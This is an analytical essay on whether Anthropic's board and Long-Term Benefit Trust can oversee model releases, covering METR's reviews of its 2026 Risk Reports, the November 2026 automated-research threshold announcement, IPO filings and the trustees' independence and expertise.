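There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's board or trust blocking a model or refusing to approve a Risk Report. Directors and trustees can change management's plans in private, so this does not prove that they have been passive. But it means the argument over whether they provide real oversight is mostly about what they could do. The closest thing to a test came in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, three months after judging in a Risk Report that it had not.

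### What is known of their record

The clearest evidence of oversight should come from the rule requiring joint approval for decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic probably did not need this approval for its February and August 2026 analyses of automated research. Both times it argued that the risk was low in absolute terms, so it did not have to compare itself with competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August takes a similar approach to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Another part of either report, such as the analysis of biological weapons, could still have required joint approval.

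The rule guards against people openly arguing that a dangerous model is worth releasing, but not against people mistakenly believing that the model is safe.

The February report shows why that matters. In it, Anthropic argued that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about overall risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion, but because of evidence that appeared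 after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review seems to have had some effect. It is unknown whether any director or trustee had already raised the same problems. The trust almost certainly did not require the review, because it gained the power to do so only nine days before METR published.

The trustees can address the public through their commentary at the end of Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The commentary would be most useful if it listed the releases the trustees questioned and what management did in response.

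### The threshold announcement of November 2026

In the August report, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of this work. The RSP's threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling.

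METR disagreed in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The review drew on a larger investigation, which METR published the same day. Anthropic had given METR data on training and unreleased models and let it interview staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

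Anthropic's own position changed within days. Early that week, it had told prospective investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic amended the S-1 to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

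This sequence does not prove the August report wrong. METR said only that an earlier crossing was plausible, and Anthropic had three more months of evidence by November. But if the July models had crossed the threshold, management had misjudged one of the most important questions in the policy. The board and the trust had a right only to be told management's answer to that question.

The board had a more direct part in setting the threshold. Version 3.4, which needed the board's approval, made the test for accelerated research stricter on July 8, a week before the August report's coverage date. The change probably did not decide the result, although the timing looks convenient, because by Anthropic's own estimate its research had not reached even the doubling that the earlier, looser test required.

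### What the threshold set in motion

GovAI explained when version 3.0 appeared that meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. This does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, though the policy's conditional promises to delay a model could also apply.

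The main consequence for the board and the trust is that they may now be able to force an external review by finding that a Risk Report is significantly redacted. That depends on whether the report covers a model past the threshold, which is unclear because Anthropic relied on its expectations of future models. The next Risk Report may settle this, but Anthropic has until mid-February 2027 to publish it. The trust also has a separate power to require a review, whether or not the model is past the threshold.

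GovAI pointed out that older versions of the policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could bring very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. The lighter consequences under version 3 may have made the November announcement easier. They are good for candour, but they also mean that the announcement gave the board and the Trust little new power.

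Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO make such judgments, and it is not publicly known whether they consulted the board or the trust about this one. The directors had a strong reason to take an interest anyway, because American securities law can make them personally liable for serious misstatements in a registration statement. The trustees had no equivalent responsibility for the filing.

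Outsiders cannot fully check the judgment either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and suggested that Congress obtain the full report. The trustees could request it under their information contract with Anthropic, read it, and tell the public whether they agreed with the company's conclusion, which no outsider can do at present.

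### Can they stop a release if they are only told about it?

The most basic objection is that management makes the decisions and the board and the Trust are mostly just informed of them. The GovAI researchers suggested requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. They thought this would be a relatively small burden and would make the company meaningfully more accountable.

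For *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) put the question of who can refuse a release to Kevin Frazier, who runs a University of Texas programme on AI and law. Frazier had not seen "any explicit mandate" for Anthropic to defer to its board. Anthropic's prospectus left the matter unclear, but the RSP gives the decision to the chief executive and the RSO, except in cases that rely heavily on marginal risk.

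Anthropic's defence is that the trust has real power. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. On this view, the trustees' right to be informed matters more than it seems, because a chief executive who ignores their concerns must answer to a board they mostly chose. This is a reasonable account of how the trust could influence the company over several years, but it is less convincing for a single release.

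Suppose the trustees learn at a briefing that Anthropic will launch a model in ten days, and they think its safeguards are too weak. They would presumably first talk to management and to the directors they appointed. That could well be enough, since neither management nor the board would want a public dispute with the trust over safety. If those talks failed, they would need four votes on a full board of seven.

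The trustees can replace three directors by themselves, but replacing the fourth, "designated" director may require a vote of Anthropic's employees. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a TechCrunch article, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for this seat, or its decision to remove the director without cause, and refer the matter to the employees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Nasdaq normally requires an independent committee, but Anthropic can include an executive because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", which is exempt from the rule.

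The trustees would be unlikely to get through a committee dispute and a staff vote in ten days. Any new directors would also need time to study the evidence, and might then support the launch. The trust can act much faster when it already has four directors who share its concerns. In late October 2026 it had only three, because one of its seats was still vacant.

The power would still have some value after a model's launch. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so a new board could order the company to withdraw one. This would prevent further misuse but could not take back dangerous instructions that users had already obtained.

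The directors may also be following the models more closely than the RSP requires. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both apparently chosen by the trust. If they regularly discuss upcoming models with staff, they could spot a problem before a launch and ask the full board to meet. This is probably the most realistic way for the trust's appointments to affect a particular release.

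A board's legal power to dismiss an executive may fail if the staff oppose its use, as happened at OpenAI. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors responsible for the firing left. The case did not test safety oversight, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns. At Anthropic, the employees' vote on the designated director would give staff opposition a formal role.

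OpenAI has since adopted a more direct safeguard. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee of its non-profit foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Anthropic's RSP gives neither the board nor the trust such a broad power. But the OpenAI committee may not be fully independent. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, where the potential profits could influence them.

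Commercial pressure will matter at Anthropic too. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target. The pause that Dario Amodei announced on November 30 suggests that management is sometimes willing to hold models back, but it is little evidence of what the board or the trust could do if management wanted to go ahead with a release.

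### Are the trustees independent and expert enough?

Frazier called the choice of five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Only one of those first trustees remains. None of the trustees holds equity in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

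Anthropic said that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee only since January 2026, had stepped down from the trust to join the company. His move exposed another possible conflict of interest, because a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to avoid disputes with its management. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected any decision. A mandatory waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company would reduce this problem.

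The trustees' expertise is a separate concern. The four current trustees made their careers in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, who left in 2024.

Trustees do not need to build AI models to ask good questions about them. METR's criticisms of the February report concerned sample size, survey design and a miscounted answer. Bernanke or Christopher Stubbs could easily have understood these criticisms, though neither had joined the trust at the time. Kahn reported that Stubbs also belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Judging how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research is harder. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

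The trustees can get help with such questions by requiring an external review, but the result depends on the reviewers' access. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review of the misalignment section "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR had much better access for its November investigation. The trust could insist on similar access when it approves reviewers.

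The trustees' willingness to confront management is the hardest thing to judge from outside. The policy required Anthropic to consult them about the looser security standard of May 2025 and the stricter research threshold of July 2026, but their advice on both remains private. They may have had good reasons to support the changes, or they may have objected and been overruled, since the board did not need their consent.

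### Secrecy, empty seats and the power to overrule

For three years, outsiders had to judge the trust without seeing the agreement that governs it. The agreement's publication in October 2026 largely resolves the complaint about the trust's rules, but the trustees' deliberations are still private. Aprill similarly argued that it is hard to know how well AI companies in general are governed because the law requires them to disclose so little.

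The empty seats are harder to excuse, because the trust had considerable control over how quickly to fill them. While the trust lacked a majority on the board, the board approved version 3.4 and Anthropic prepared to go public. A careful search for a good director can take months, and a poor choice could do more damage than a vacancy. But the vacancy made ties possible, and loops found that the chief executive could break them, which weakened the trust where its defenders say it is strongest.

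If Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 is correct, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so even a full board might not protect it from them. Anthropic answers in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If they and their staff care more about safety than outside investors do, that power is safer with them. But the trust would then be a weak check on the founders, two of whom run the company.

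In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed the wider problem of what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. An override would be a drastic step that takes time to organise, and the founders would probably damage the company's reputation for caution by using it. Management would have little need for an override in a dispute over one model, because it could launch the model before the trust had changed the board.
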